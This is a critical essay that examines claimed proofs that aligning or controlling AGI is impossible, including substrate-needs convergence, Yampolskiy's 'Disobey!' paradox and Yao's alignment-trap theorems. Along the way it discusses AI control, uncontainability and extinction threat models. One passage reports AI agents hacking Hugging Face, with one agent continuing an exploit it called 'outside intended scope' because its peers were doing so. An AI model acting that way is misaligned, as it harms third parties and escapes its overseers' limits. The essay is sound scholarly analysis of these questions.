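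Even if all of this is true, the conclusion does not follow. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C by tracking the temperature, without tracking individual air molecules. Similarly, a controller that can track only a tiny fraction of effects may succeed if it tracks the ones that matter. Ellen rightly asks whether the degree of control possible exceeds the degree necessary, but his comparison of everything selection can act on with everything a controller can track does not answer that question.

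*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* uses two examples from physics to consider whether AGI's effects on the world can be predicted. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to predict. When three bodies orbit one another, small errors in a simulation grow until the simulation is useless. If AGI's effects are more like the second example, nobody can predict them for long.

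But control doesn't always require long-range prediction. The Earth, Moon and Sun all pull on a spacecraft, and engineers get it to its destination by repeatedly measuring its position and correcting its course. The analogy therefore supports the premise only if errors grow faster than the controller can correct them. The writer says that proving the premise is "beyond the scope of this post".

A harmful variant can stay rare even though selection favours it, provided that correction is fast enough. If its numbers grow by 5 per cent per generation when nothing opposes it, they increase about 130-fold in a hundred generations. If inspectors also remove 10 per cent of the copies in each generation, the numbers change by a factor of 1.05 × 0.9, or 0.945, and after a hundred generations less than half a per cent of the original number remains. If new copies also keep arising by accident, the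 total settles at about eighteen times the number that arise per generation.

Ellen can fairly reply that inspectors remove only the variants they can detect and leave the rest to spread, much as antibiotics leave resistant bacteria behind. An undetectable variant grows at the full 5 per cent. But to cause extinction, the variants also have to change the surroundings enough to kill everyone, and a controller can look for that change directly, whatever is causing it. For example, an oxygen meter will show whether the air is losing oxygen. Ellen could answer that no meter would detect some changes until it was too late to reverse them. That is possible, but it is an empirical claim about how damage builds up, and it has to hold for every AGI to justify the word "must".

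The argument about timing has a similar gap. Ellen writes that "long term" means infinite time in theory and decades to centuries in practice, and he reports Landry's estimate that selection would cause ecosystem-wide extinction in less than 500 years. He gives several reasons to expect machines to evolve faster than animals did, including that they can copy code almost instantly and build new hardware in days to months. These reasons suggest that the process would be quick by biological standards, but neither 500 years nor any other figure follows from them.

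### Objections and the replies to them

One critic asked Ellen why failures should build up towards lethality, since semiconductor factories are full of automated systems whose failures do not accumulate until everyone inside is dead. People and machines notice errors and correct them. Ellen replied that such factories depend on human workers and on much of the human economy. If a factory harmed too many people, the others would stop working there, so the market removes the deadliest factories even where nobody designed a safeguard. Self-sufficient machinery would not face this pressure and would have only its control mechanisms to limit harm. Ellen is right that this makes the safety record of factories weak evidence about AGI, but no one has yet shown that control mechanisms would fail without market pressure.

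Another reader suggested that an AI could run many copies of itself, which would constantly check one another's software and shut down any copy that had changed, so random corruption would almost never survive. Ellen accepts that error correction works well for individual bits, which have a definite right value. He doubts that it extends to a neural network's mistakes or an automated economy's side effects, because errors there are much harder to define. His doubt is reasonable, but it isn't enough to establish the argument, because the checking could still keep the AI's goals intact, and an AI with intact goals could keep looking for harmful side effects.

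A defender of the theory answered a similar objection by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight. Boeing and its regulator had procedures that should have prevented this, and had tightened them after two earlier crashes. The example shows that careful organisations overlook things. But the argument for convergence requires failures to accumulate faster than people learn from them, and a single accident gives no information about that.

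Some critics argue that machines could restrain themselves. In a long debate with Ellen, a reader called Mitchell pointed out that people teach infants to use the toilet and that most Hindus have never accepted eating cows, although they could. Similarly, an AI might have an instinct against pollution, and a civilisation of AIs might have a culture that forbids exploiting the Earth. Ellen answered that infants depend on adults and evolved to learn from them, whereas self-sufficient machinery would not depend on people. Ellen added that cows and humans need much the same environment, and that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, which is a short time in evolution. Ellen's main objection was that nearly all of the machine population would have to restrain itself, because a small unrestrained group could keep growing.

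The last point is the strongest, because a rule that 99 per cent of machines follow may not protect anyone from the rest. But the restrained majority could police the minority, as Mitchell suggested when he mentioned redundant safeguards that would all have to fail at once. Whether policing can work again depends on how much control is possible.

A commenter on *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* accepted the theory for the sake of argument. He imagined a villager who loves his neighbours and learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill them at the next full moon. The villager would kill himself before then and, if he could, would also make sure that no werewolf could bite anyone again. An aligned AGI that discovered substrate-needs convergence might likewise prevent people from building another AGI and then shut itself down. A defender of the theory replied that this assumes what it sets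 out to prove, that an AGI can be aligned. But the theory is supposed to hold for an AGI "regardless of its initially engineered values", so a critic may fairly start with one that has good values. The defender also replied that the AGI might lose its good values before it worked out the danger, or that it might care about other things too. Both are possible, but the objection works if even one AGI acts in time.

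The werewolf story shows that the convergence version could be true even if the existence version is false, because an AGI could be aligned for the whole of a short life. The story does not refute the convergence version, which covers only AGI that persists.

Machines could also leave Earth. Mitchell noted that they would have the rest of the solar system to use, and another reader proposed that an aligned AI keep most of its infrastructure on uninhabited planets. Ellen compared this to expecting an invasive species in Australia to decide to move to another island. Populations do not make decisions, and the machines that stayed would save the resources needed for the journey and multiply. This is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to leave on their own, but it does not rule out an AI that can coordinate the whole population, unless such coordination is impossible, which is the premise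 in dispute.

On symbiosis, Ellen argues that organisms that cooperate share the same basic chemistry and have something to exchange, and that people would have nothing to offer machinery that no longer needed them. That makes cooperation for mutual benefit unlikely. But one species can live with another without giving it anything in return, as barnacles do on whales.

One reader suggested that an AI worried about its substrate could move to a biological one. Ellen replied that it would then no longer be artificial, so it would not count as AGI. Critics who call the argument unfalsifiable are objecting to replies like this, which protect the conclusion by narrowing the definition. A safe biological AI would still matter to people who want to know whether advanced AI will kill them.

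*What if Alignment is Not Enough?* also considers whether the machinery might stop before consuming the last pockets of life because they were no longer worth the trouble. It calls this "grasping at straws" and places the burden of proof on the sceptic. That may be fair if the claim is only that the end of life is plausible. But someone who claims that no AGI could ever stop has to show why, and a sceptic can refute that claim by describing one that could.

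Mitchell concluded that Ellen had described a plausible scenario, not a deduction. He thought the ecological perspective was valuable, but that calling the outcome logically inevitable made it less persuasive. He added that critics could easily construct toy worlds in which an intelligent system manages its own evolution, so Ellen had to explain why no mind in the real world could do the same. Ellen answered with the limits on control described above, and compared his critics to colleagues who wipe a mathematician's axioms off a chalkboard, write up their own, and then complain that the proof doesn't work.

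The comparison would be fair if the chalkboard contained a derivation of the premise about control. Ellen passed on comments from a reader of the exchange, who thought this premise seemed more asserted than proven. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* itself claims only to make the case for plausibility. Ellen also said that alignment being unsolvable in practice would be reason enough to restrict AI development. He may be right, but that is a policy judgement, which a persuasive scenario can support without an impossibility result.

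### The dispute over the word "proof"

Landry has claimed much more than plausibility, and his vocabulary makes the claim hard to assess. One critic complained that properly understanding his work would require reading *An Immanent Metaphysics*, a 517-page book that uses words such as "proof", "theorem", "axiom" and "omniscient" in non-standard senses. The critic looked through a 134-page version and couldn't make sense of it. He found about fifty pages of Landry's articles fairly coherent, but oddly worded and overconfident. He thought anyone who claims to have established a scientific fact must communicate it in a clear and standard way.

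Ellen accepted part of this. He said that he and Landry now wrote "formal reasoning" instead of "proof", because readers took "proof" to mean a mathematical proof. He added that people also construct proofs outside mathematical notation, for example when they verify software and hardware. But engineers who verify software use languages with published rules, and a program can usually check each step. Landry's reasoning is no easier to check under the new name. By Ellen's own account, it combines computer programs with "precise analytical language" that other researchers cannot readily follow.

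When a reader asked for a link to the proof of the premise about control, Ellen didn't provide one. He wrote that people would first have to understand the shape of the argument, and that the conversation usually failed if they spent less than a fifth as much time on it as he did. He compared the situation to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which also required a new formal language. The comparison is not very favourable to Landry, because John von Neumann understood Gödel's first theorem well enough to derive a further result from it within three months of its announcement in September 1930.

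Ellen also mentioned that Jim Rutt, a former chairman of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, was sceptical of metaphysics but read Landry's book and then interviewed him. That is a reason to give Landry a hearing, but it is not evidence for or against the validity of his inference.

### The hashiness model

The most promising response to these complaints was to translate the reasoning into mathematics. Landry worked towards this in conversations with Anders Sandberg, a futures researcher. According to *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability*, they discussed control theory and a framework of inputs and outputs, then arrived at a "hashiness" model in their fifth conversation.

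Sandberg proposed representing both the AGI and the system that keeps it aligned as functions that turn strings of bits into other strings of bits. These functions would differ in how many logical operations they require and in their hashiness, meaning how much they mix information. A hash function scrambles data so thoroughly that changing one bit of the input changes about half the bits of the output. Researchers could use this model to ask when the alignment system can keep the output within a desired set.

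Suppose a controller can choose the input to a function and wants a safe output. If the function copies its input, the controller can pick a safe output and feed it in. If the function scrambles its input like a good hash, the controller can do no better than try inputs one by one. When one output in a thousand is safe, this takes about a thousand attempts on average. When an output is safe only if 40 particular bits have the right values, it takes about 2^40 attempts, or roughly a trillion.

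The model therefore lets us state how limited control is, and under what conditions. Applying it to a real AGI requires the further premise that the AGI mixes information to the required degree. Engineers generally try to avoid such mixing, so that, for example, turning a steering wheel slightly turns a car only slightly. The arrangement of safe and lethal outputs also matters. If the lethal ones lie together, a controller can keep well away from them, but if they are scattered among the safe ones, it may have to check each output separately. Ellen says the model is meant to make conservative assumptions about both the mixing and the arrangement.

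*Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* recruited people to work on this at AI Safety Camp, a programme of part-time research projects. It stated that nobody had yet constructed a theorem in mathematical notation that proved uncontainability from empirically sound premises. The organisers aimed to draft at least one paper by April 2025. They asked applicants not to look for flaws until they understood the model, which had taken eight hours of conversation to explain to Sandberg. A published theorem would make that request unnecessary, since readers could look for flaws while learning the model.

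The project planned to prove uncontainability first and address convergence on extinction afterwards. Even if the first stage had fully succeeded, it would have established only the guarantee version, and only for systems that fit the model.

*AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs* describes what the team had achieved by the end of the programme. Thibaud Veron and Aybars Kocoglu worked on the project, with Ellen as project lead, Landry as supervisor and Sandberg as research lead. The summary calls their work a "first, exploratory step" towards finding out which parameters matter and how quickly the resources needed for control increase. It leaves open whether the increase is linear, exponential or marked by abrupt transitions.

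If the resources needed for control grow in proportion to the size of the system, a larger system can meet the need by devoting a fixed share of its resources to safety. If they grow exponentially, no fixed share will be enough for long. The premise that control must fail depends on something like exponential growth, which the project set out to investigate. As of October 2026, the project does not appear to have published a theorem or any further paper.

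The critic who disliked Landry's vocabulary did not expect a paper written with Sandberg to be the work of a crank. He predicted that it would prove something like the good regulator theorem, according to which every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. He thought such a result would be slightly relevant to AI, but that its premises would be too strong for it to settle much.

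### The order to disobey

Yampolskiy's paradox of the order "Disobey!" is only a few lines long, which makes it easier to see which definition it depends on. In *Limits to the Controllability of AGI*, Yampolskiy, von Wendt and Ellen compare it to the liar paradox, "This sentence is false", and to Gödel's use of self-reference. They conclude that safe explicit control is impossible because the AI can neither obey nor disobey the order.

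An ordinary command specifies a set of behaviours, and an AI obeys by doing one of them. "Stop the car" specifies those in which the car stops. The order "Disobey!" would have to specify a set containing exactly the behaviours that are not in it. No such set exists, so nothing the AI does could count as obeying. The paradox rules out control only if "control" means carrying out every command that anyone can put into words, including those that specify nothing to do.

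Under that definition, the argument doesn't need self-reference. Yampolskiy and his co-authors distinguish their paradox from orders that nobody can fulfil, such as drawing a four-sided triangle. But if control requires an AI to carry out every order, any such order already makes control impossible.

Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey gives a more useful definition of control, in which one system controls another if it can influence the other to bring about a desired set of states. Someone who says "Disobey!" has not named any set of states, so the AI has not failed to bring one about. The person can still stop the car by saying "stop".

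Yampolskiy himself writes that explicit control, in which a machine follows orders precisely, is "not a desirable type of control", partly because orders can conflict and language is ambiguous. He illustrates four kinds of control with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger needs a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to a gym without waiting for a command, because it has decided that exercise would be beneficial.

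The paradox therefore rules out only the kind of control he already rejects. To reach a general conclusion, Yampolskiy and colleagues argue that delegated control leaves people with no control at all, and that implicit and aligned control are compromises between the two extremes that guarantee neither control nor safety. This does not follow from the failure of the extremes. A shower can be freezing at one end of the dial and scalding at the other, but comfortable in between. A commenter made a similar complaint, saying the arguments were mostly about "grossly non-central semantics". Linda Linsefors thought the summary highlighted some of the weakest parts of Yampolskiy's paper and undersold its survey of impossibility results from other fields.

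The case against delegated control also depends on a demanding definition of safety. Yampolskiy and his co-authors write that as long as a superintelligence's values differ from ours, "we are not in control and we are not safe". If safety requires identical values, a patient is not safe with a doctor who cares more about exercise than the patient does.

In an interview that *Why They Disagree* analyses, Yampolskiy similarly equates permanent AI safety with writing the most complex software ever made without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a hundred years or more. No one has done that with complex software, but safety requires only the absence of fatal bugs, and most bugs are not fatal. This weaker condition may be easier to meet.

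Sawsan Haider, who also argues that complete control of AGI is unattainable, avoids this problem by defining complete control at the start as people being able to fully predict what the AI will do and the AI always meeting its safety requirements. Readers can then see that the conclusion does not cover an AI that people can predict well enough to rely on.

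## Defining alignment so that the claim can be tested

*'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Haider, 2026) collects definitions from the research literature that differ on whose wishes count. Under one, an AI is aligned if it acts in accordance with human values. Another requires it to pursue the goals its designers envisioned, and a third requires that application developers be able to tune it to the norms and values of its users. A chatbot that a casino designs to keep gamblers playing could meet the second definition and fail the first.

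Definitions also differ in the kind of test they set, which matters more for a claim of impossibility. The table compares four kinds of test. For each one, the details can be chosen to make the claim trivially true or trivially false.

| An AGI is aligned if | "Impossible" then means | Trivially true if | Trivially false if | Who would accept the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It conforms to a target fixed in advance | Every AGI departs from that target | The target contradicts itself | Doing nothing meets the target | Developers and testers, who compare behaviour with a specification |
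| Its consequences turn out to be good | Every AGI has bad consequences | Any harm counts, however distant | Lucky escapes count as good consequences | People who care about results more than about how they came about |
| Humans survive it, or its chance of killing them all is below X per cent | Every AGI ends human life, or has at least that chance of doing so | X is so small that no machine of any kind passes | X is 100, or an AGI passes by switching itself off | Nearly everyone as a minimum, but few as a full definition |
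| It fails with probability below ε over a stated set of situations | Every AGI fails at least that often | ε is zero | The set contains only easy situations | Safety engineers and regulators |

### Fixed targets and inert machines

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes between instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values as possible targets for alignment. A smoker who asks a household robot for cigarettes has given it an instruction and revealed a preference. The smoker may also wish not to want cigarettes, and has an interest in staying healthy. No robot can serve all of these at once, but that doesn't show that serving any one of them is impossible.

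If the target is fixed in advance, people can identify misalignment without waiting to see whether it does damage. In 2026, AI agents made by OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, notes that the evaluation organisation METR called this a "misalignment incident". One agent wrote that the exploit was "outside intended scope" but that its peers were doing it, so it should continue. The agents had departed from a target they could state themselves, and this would be true even if the attack had been harmless.

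A thermostat meets the target of keeping a room at 20 °C, but it doesn't refute the existence version because it isn't an AGI. An AGI that could design drugs and run companies but declines every request is a harder case. If the target is never to hurt anyone, this system meets it, and the existence version is false. Neither side of the debate has such a machine in mind, and both can exclude it by adding some useful work to the target.

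Some targets are too demanding for anything to meet. If one neighbour wants a tree felled and the other wants to keep it, no AI, person or court can satisfy both. Arrow's conditions are a less obvious example.

### Judging by results

People who live with an AGI may care only about its effects on the world. But if alignment is judged by those effects alone, the verdict depends on when the judgement is made and on facts that nobody could have known. Großmann imagines an AI that helps a pharmaceutical company optimise a protein interaction. Later, a pathogen emerges that relies on a closely related interaction, so the same capability could help someone do harm. Whether the AI was aligned would then depend on a pathogen that may not have existed when it acted.

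If alignment is defined by outcomes and any later harm is enough to make an AGI misaligned, then no AGI is aligned. That standard is too strict, since it would also make the inventor of the bicycle misaligned because people get hurt in bicycle accidents. If good results are enough, an AGI that was about to poison everyone when a power cut stopped it counts as aligned. Anyone who defines alignment by outcomes needs to say when the outcomes will be judged and how harms will be weighed against benefits.

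### Survival as a minimum

Landry's test is limited to the conditions people need to live, which avoids most disagreements about values. Under this test, an AGI is "not aligned" if its continued existence "for sure" eventually changes all of the planet's habitable zones so much that existing mammals could not survive there, and humanity goes extinct prematurely. Ellen gives a similar test based on the conditions that existing humans could survive.

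A critic objected that an AGI could be catastrophic even if it stopped existing a year later, and that an AGI that made the Earth uninhabitable in a trillion years might still be a good outcome. Ellen accepted both points and said he was concerned with convergence on extinction. The words "for sure" are also a problem because, read literally, they would exclude an AGI with a 99 per cent chance of ending human life from the "not aligned" category.

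Ellen's ceiling of X per cent fixes this, but it matters whether the chance of extinction only has to be below X or someone has to guarantee that it is. Ellen calls the lack of such a guarantee "uncontainability". *Formalize the Hashiness Model of AGI Uncontainability* explains this as insufficiently "complete" control, but doesn't specify how complete the control must be. If X is zero and a guarantee is required, even a thermostat fails, because nobody can guarantee that it will never contribute to a chain of events that ends in extinction.

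Landry also suggested calling an AI unaligned if it reduces the complexity of ecosystems by more than X per cent. Farming has also done this, so if X is small, most civilisations would count as unaligned too. Survival alone is too weak to be a full definition, since an AGI that kept everyone healthy in cages would meet it.

### Failure rates

*Admissibility Alignment* (2026) treats alignment as a property of the distribution of outcomes under varying conditions, and one that needs continued monitoring. A testable version of this claim has to specify the situations, how often each occurs, what counts as failure, and the highest acceptable probability of failure, ε. Failure could be defined as departing from a fixed target or as causing human deaths.

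The choice of ε depends on whether it applies to a decision, a year or a century. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, calculates that an AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 11.6 days. Keeping the chance of any failure in a century below 1 per cent would require a failure rate below about three in a million billion decisions. Großmann warns that rare failures add up when people use a system millions of times, and that a system that copies itself can spread a single failure. But Yao calls each of these failures catastrophic, although the paper defines error to include any harm.

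### Yao's alignment trap

Yao argues that alignment through machine learning rests on "a fundamental logical contradiction" and offers five groups of mathematical results as confirmation. Yao calls these results an "airtight case", but later describes the paper as "not a declaration of impossibility" and allows for systems that are safe by construction.

The supposed contradiction is that people use machine learning because they cannot write down every rule for complex behaviour, yet teaching an AI a safety rule requires examples covering all of its boundaries, which requires knowing the whole rule. But people can often label examples without being able to state a rule. Nobody can write down complete rules for recognising cats, yet machines have learned to recognise them from labelled photographs. These machines make some mistakes, so the argument may show that learning from examples is never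 perfect. Yao's conclusion is about "perfect AI safety", so whether it applies to alignment depends on whether alignment has to be perfect.

Yao argues that it nearly does. In the paper, a policy is a rule that assigns an output to every input, and its alignment error is the share of inputs for which the output does any harm. More capable systems can do more damage, so society tolerates a lower chance of catastrophe. Yao expresses this with a formula from risk analysis, F × N^α ≤ k, where F is the acceptable frequency of an accident, N is the number of deaths, and α and k are constants. As the possible damage grows without limit, the acceptable frequency and the acceptable alignment error both approach zero.

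If damage means deaths, however, it can't grow without limit, because there are only about eight billion people. Suppose α is 1 and society accepts a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of an accident that kills ten people. By the same formula, it accepts about one chance in 800 billion per year of an accident that kills everyone, which is extremely demanding but not zero. The proof also assumes that any fixed error rate carries some risk of catastrophe, which is false for a system whose errors are all minor. And even if society did demand perfection, that wouldn't be evidence about what engineers can build.

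### Do safe policies have measure zero?

Training a neural network adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Each combination of parameter values is a point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Yao claims that the safe points have measure zero in this space, which means they take up no volume, as a line takes up no area on a sheet of paper. If this is right, a point picked at random has probability zero of being safe.

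We can check this with a network that has two parameters, w and b. It receives a number x between 0 and 1, and outputs wx + b, or 0 if that is negative. Suppose only outputs above 10 are harmful. If w and b are both between 0 and 1, the output never exceeds 2, so the network is safe. These safe combinations fill a square with an area of 1, so the theorem is false as stated.

Yao's proof uses a safety margin, the distance between the inputs and the boundary where the network's behaviour changes, and assumes that this margin changes continuously with the parameters. Yao then claims that a small change in the parameters can push any safe network below the required margin. But continuity implies that if a network's margin is above the minimum, all sufficiently small changes leave it above the minimum. Such a network is therefore surrounded by a region of safe networks with positive volume in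 parameter space. Yao also assumes that if there are unsafe networks arbitrarily close to every safe one, the safe networks must have measure zero, meaning that they occupy no volume. This inference is invalid. There are fractions arbitrarily close to every irrational number, yet the irrational numbers make up all of the number line except a set of measure zero.

Under a stricter definition of safety, the safe combinations do have measure zero. Suppose the tiny network is safe only if its output equals x exactly for every x. Only one combination works, w = 1 and b = 0, and a single point has no area. If we let the output be wrong by up to 0.01, the safe combinations cover an area of about 0.0004.

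Yao also tested 50,000 randomly chosen linear policies and found that 0.372 per cent of them had a hazard probability below 0.01. Yao presents this as support for the measure-zero results, but 186 policies passed, and the expected number would be zero if safe policies had measure zero. At that rate, random guessing would find a safe policy after about 270 attempts. The share could be far smaller for large networks, but developers train their networks instead of guessing.

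Yao also has a theorem that a typical training path never meets the safe set. One of its axioms is that a path starting outside the set never enters it, which is almost the whole conclusion. Training can head for a very small target, much as a ball in a bowl rolls towards the lowest point even though that point has no area. An idealised ball may get ever closer to the point without reaching it, but if any tolerance is allowed, the ball only has to come within that distance.

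Another of Yao's theorems concerns the number of safe policies rather than their measure. With m yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, there are 2^(2^m) possible policies. Yao counts exactly one as safe, for instance the policy that always outputs 0, which is the inert machine again. With two inputs, that is one policy in 16. But if an output of 1 is dangerous in only one of the four situations, eight of the 16 are safe. Even a tiny share doesn't prove much, because only one policy in 2^(2^m) correctly reports whether an odd number of the inputs are "yes", and engineers routinely build circuits that do so.

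### What a tolerance changes

Yao claims that the impossibility results still hold when ε is above zero. One supporting theorem is that verifying safety is coNP-complete, which roughly means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. The proof requires ε to be smaller than the lowest nonzero error rate a policy can have. With 20 yes-or-no inputs there are about a million situations, so if they are equally likely, ε has to be less than about one in a million. A policy that fails in just one situation exceeds this, so the tolerance doesn't allow any failures.

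Yao says that a realistic requirement of one failure in a billion falls within the hard region for any sufficiently complex system. But the upper limit of that region is 2^(−m), where m is the number of inputs. With 30 or more inputs, the limit is below one in a billion, so the theorem does not apply. Testers can then draw about three billion situations at random and, if none produces a failure, be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below one in a billion.

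Yao argues more generally, in an "inheritance" theorem, that under certain conditions, if policies with zero error have measure zero, so do policies with an error of up to ε. To prove this, Yao picks a tolerance δ smaller than ε for which the safe policies supposedly have measure zero, citing a "Lemma A.3" that does not appear in the paper. Yao then claims that every policy with an error of at most ε also has an error of at most δ. This is backwards, since a policy's error can be below ε but above δ. One of the theorem's conditions excludes arguments that depend on the error being exactly zero, but any argument that meets this condition already covers other values, so the theorem adds nothing.

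The theorem's assumption that error changes continuously with the parameters supports the opposite conclusion. If a perfectly safe policy exists and its parameters can vary slightly in every direction, then all policies with close enough parameters have an error below ε, and together they fill a region of nonzero volume in parameter space.

Yao reports that a check of the core theorems in Lean is in progress. Lean would reject the backwards step in the inheritance proof.

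Yao's point about rare disasters still holds if the definition of alignment allows a small rate of failure. An AI that learns only from experience needs about three million independent samples to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million disaster even once. This difficulty doesn't make alignment impossible, because rare disasters can be simulated, just as pilots practise engine failures in simulators even though most never have one in flight.

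### Undefined is not the same as impossible

Großmann's first objection is that alignment is underspecified because human values do not determine one unchanging target. People disagree about what the target should be, and even after choosing one, they may not know what others want or what an action will lead to. The target also changes, as norms about gender, sexuality and acceptable speech have within a few decades. AI may cause some of this change, which Großmann calls "performative target shift". For example, if people who talk to AI systems every day become more willing to let machines make decisions, systems that make more decisions will fit people's values better than before.

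A target can be undefined without being impossible to reach. The edge of a forest is poorly defined if the trees thin out gradually, but anyone can walk there once people agree where it is. A four-sided triangle, by contrast, is well defined but impossible to draw. Until someone specifies what alignment requires, the claim that every AGI fails to meet those requirements is not yet true or false.

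Some outcomes clearly miss even a vague target. People can disagree about almost everything they want from AGI and still agree that it should not kill them all. A proof that every AGI will kill everyone would therefore establish the existence version for any target they would accept. Großmann's argument cannot establish that version, because it does not show that AGI misses any particular target. He accepts that people can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. His claim that nobody can guarantee alignment in open-ended conditions is closer to the certification version.

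One reply is that people can choose a target fairly without agreeing on their values, just as the neighbours who disagree about the tree can both accept a court's ruling without changing their minds. Gabriel argued earlier that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection, rather than to identify the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling develop this idea in *A Matter of Principle* (2025), where they propose aligning AI with principles that result from fair processes. They consider human intentions, and the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless", too incomplete to guide AI systems and hard to justify to the people those systems affect.

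Großmann thinks this is more plausible than assuming a single correct system of values, but objects that it only moves the problem from finding the right values to defining a fair process. That is true, but people have more experience with defining fair processes, and the losers of an election often accept the result. To test an impossibility claim, we need a definite target that people accept, even if it isn't uniquely correct. A fair process can provide one and revise it as values change, so long as the AI does not control the process, because it could then rewrite its principles to make them easy to follow.

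*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that general principles, even when people agree on them, do not determine how to apply them in particular cases, so many decisions require further judgement. During training, annotators, the people or programs that choose the better of two responses, exercise much of this judgement. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges and uses two datasets to show how annotators implicitly rank conflicting principles. For example, if a user asks who wrote an anonymous racist post, one annotator might prefer a response that exposes the author, and another a response that protects the author's privacy.

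A definition of alignment can fill these gaps by naming someone to decide the unclear cases, or it can accept any behaviour that some reasonable reading of the principles allows. Under the second approach, the vagueness of human values would make alignment easier to achieve, because vaguer principles allow more behaviour.

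## Defining generality, and a disputed proof about learning AGI

An impossibility proof also has to define AGI, and the hardest word to define is "general". Competence across many domains could mean success in every environment a computer could simulate, in every task an educated adult can do, or only in the tasks that keep a population of machines running. These definitions cover very different systems, so a proof that uses one may not apply to the others.

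### Four definitions of generality

One of the broadest definitions comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The agent takes actions, and the environment responds with observations and rewards. The agent's score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

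- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given the same history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ.
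- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the agent's universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. If an agent's expected reward is 0.8 in an environment with a 3-bit description, that environment adds 0.8 × 1/8, or 0.1, to its score. An expected reward of 0.4 in an environment with a 5-bit description adds only 0.4 × 1/32, or 0.0125. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low, because chess is complex and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter calculate that it would score lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one.

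The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this use of Occam's razor. The weights also depend on the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter expect the choice among reasonable languages to make little difference, but a 20-bit difference in description length changes an environment's weight about a million-fold.

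Legg and Hutter's measure gives agents a score, but an impossibility proof needs a threshold that separates AGI from other systems. The highest possible score would be an unrealistic threshold, because it belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run. A human-level threshold would be more realistic, but nobody knows what a human would score. Nobody can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can compute K for every environment.

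Under another definition, a system is general if it can compute any computable function, a property computer scientists call Turing-completeness. This is too strict if we count memory limits, because no physical computer has enough memory to compute every such function. If we ignore those limits, the definition is too lenient, because a home computer from the 1980s qualifies.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues instead define an AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. They divide cognition into ten domains, including mathematics, working memory, visual processing and speed, and adapt tests that psychologists use on people. Each domain contributes 10 per cent of the total, and an AGI scores 100 per cent. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent. Both models scored zero for storing new long-term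 memories.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that an average lets strength in one domain hide a complete lack of ability in another. A system could score 90 per cent without being able to form any long-term memories. This objection matters for measuring progress, but it doesn't affect what counts as an AGI, since a score of 100 per cent requires full marks in every domain.

The ten-domain definition from Hendrycks and colleagues leaves out physical abilities, whereas *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) gives sensing and movement half the weight in its measure of generality, so a system with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would score 50 per cent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the ten-domain definition also leaves unclear whether answering prompts is enough. Anyone arguing that alignment is impossible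 for AI that pursues its own goals would need to settle this, because a system might pass every test and still do nothing until prompted.

Ellen's definition, self-sufficient learning machinery, is more about how machines sustain themselves than how well they think. The table shows how four systems fare under each definition, with the Legg–Hutter threshold set at the maximum.

| | Highest Legg–Hutter score | Computes every computable function | Adult level in all ten domains | Self-sufficient machinery |
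|---|---|---|---|---|
| A home computer from the 1980s | No | Only with unlimited memory | No | No |
| A well-educated adult with pen and paper | No | Only with unlimited paper and time | Yes, though not an AI | No |
| A program in a data centre that passes every cognitive test | No | Only with unlimited memory | Yes | No |
| An automated economy that builds and repairs itself | No | Only with unlimited memory | Not necessarily | Yes |

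### Why broad definitions make theorems easy

If an AGI has to do well in every environment that a computer could simulate, we can quickly prove that no program is an AGI. For any program whose actions are determined by what it has observed, an environment can run a copy of the program to compute its next action, then reward only a different action. The program never gets a reward there, although another program could.

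The proof works because the definition lets us choose the environment after seeing the program. For the same reason, the proof has no practical consequences. Nobody needs an AGI to succeed in a world designed to thwart it, and people could not do so either. Legg and Hutter's score is less demanding because it adds up results across environments, so an agent that fails in one loses only the points it could have earned there.

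A definition of AGI that nothing can meet causes a further problem for the claim that every AGI is misaligned. The claim would be true only because there are no AGIs, and the claim that every AGI is aligned would be true for the same reason. Gumbau Mezquita's claim that safety and generality are in tension also depends on how much a system must be able to do to count as general.

Real machines could meet the ten-domain definition, but it provides far fewer premises for a proof. A proof that derived misalignment from adult-level cognitive abilities alone would also apply to every capable adult, including kind ones, so a proof needs an extra premise about how AGIs differ from people. Ellen's definition supplies such premises, since machinery wears out and has to replace its parts, but no existing system meets that definition.

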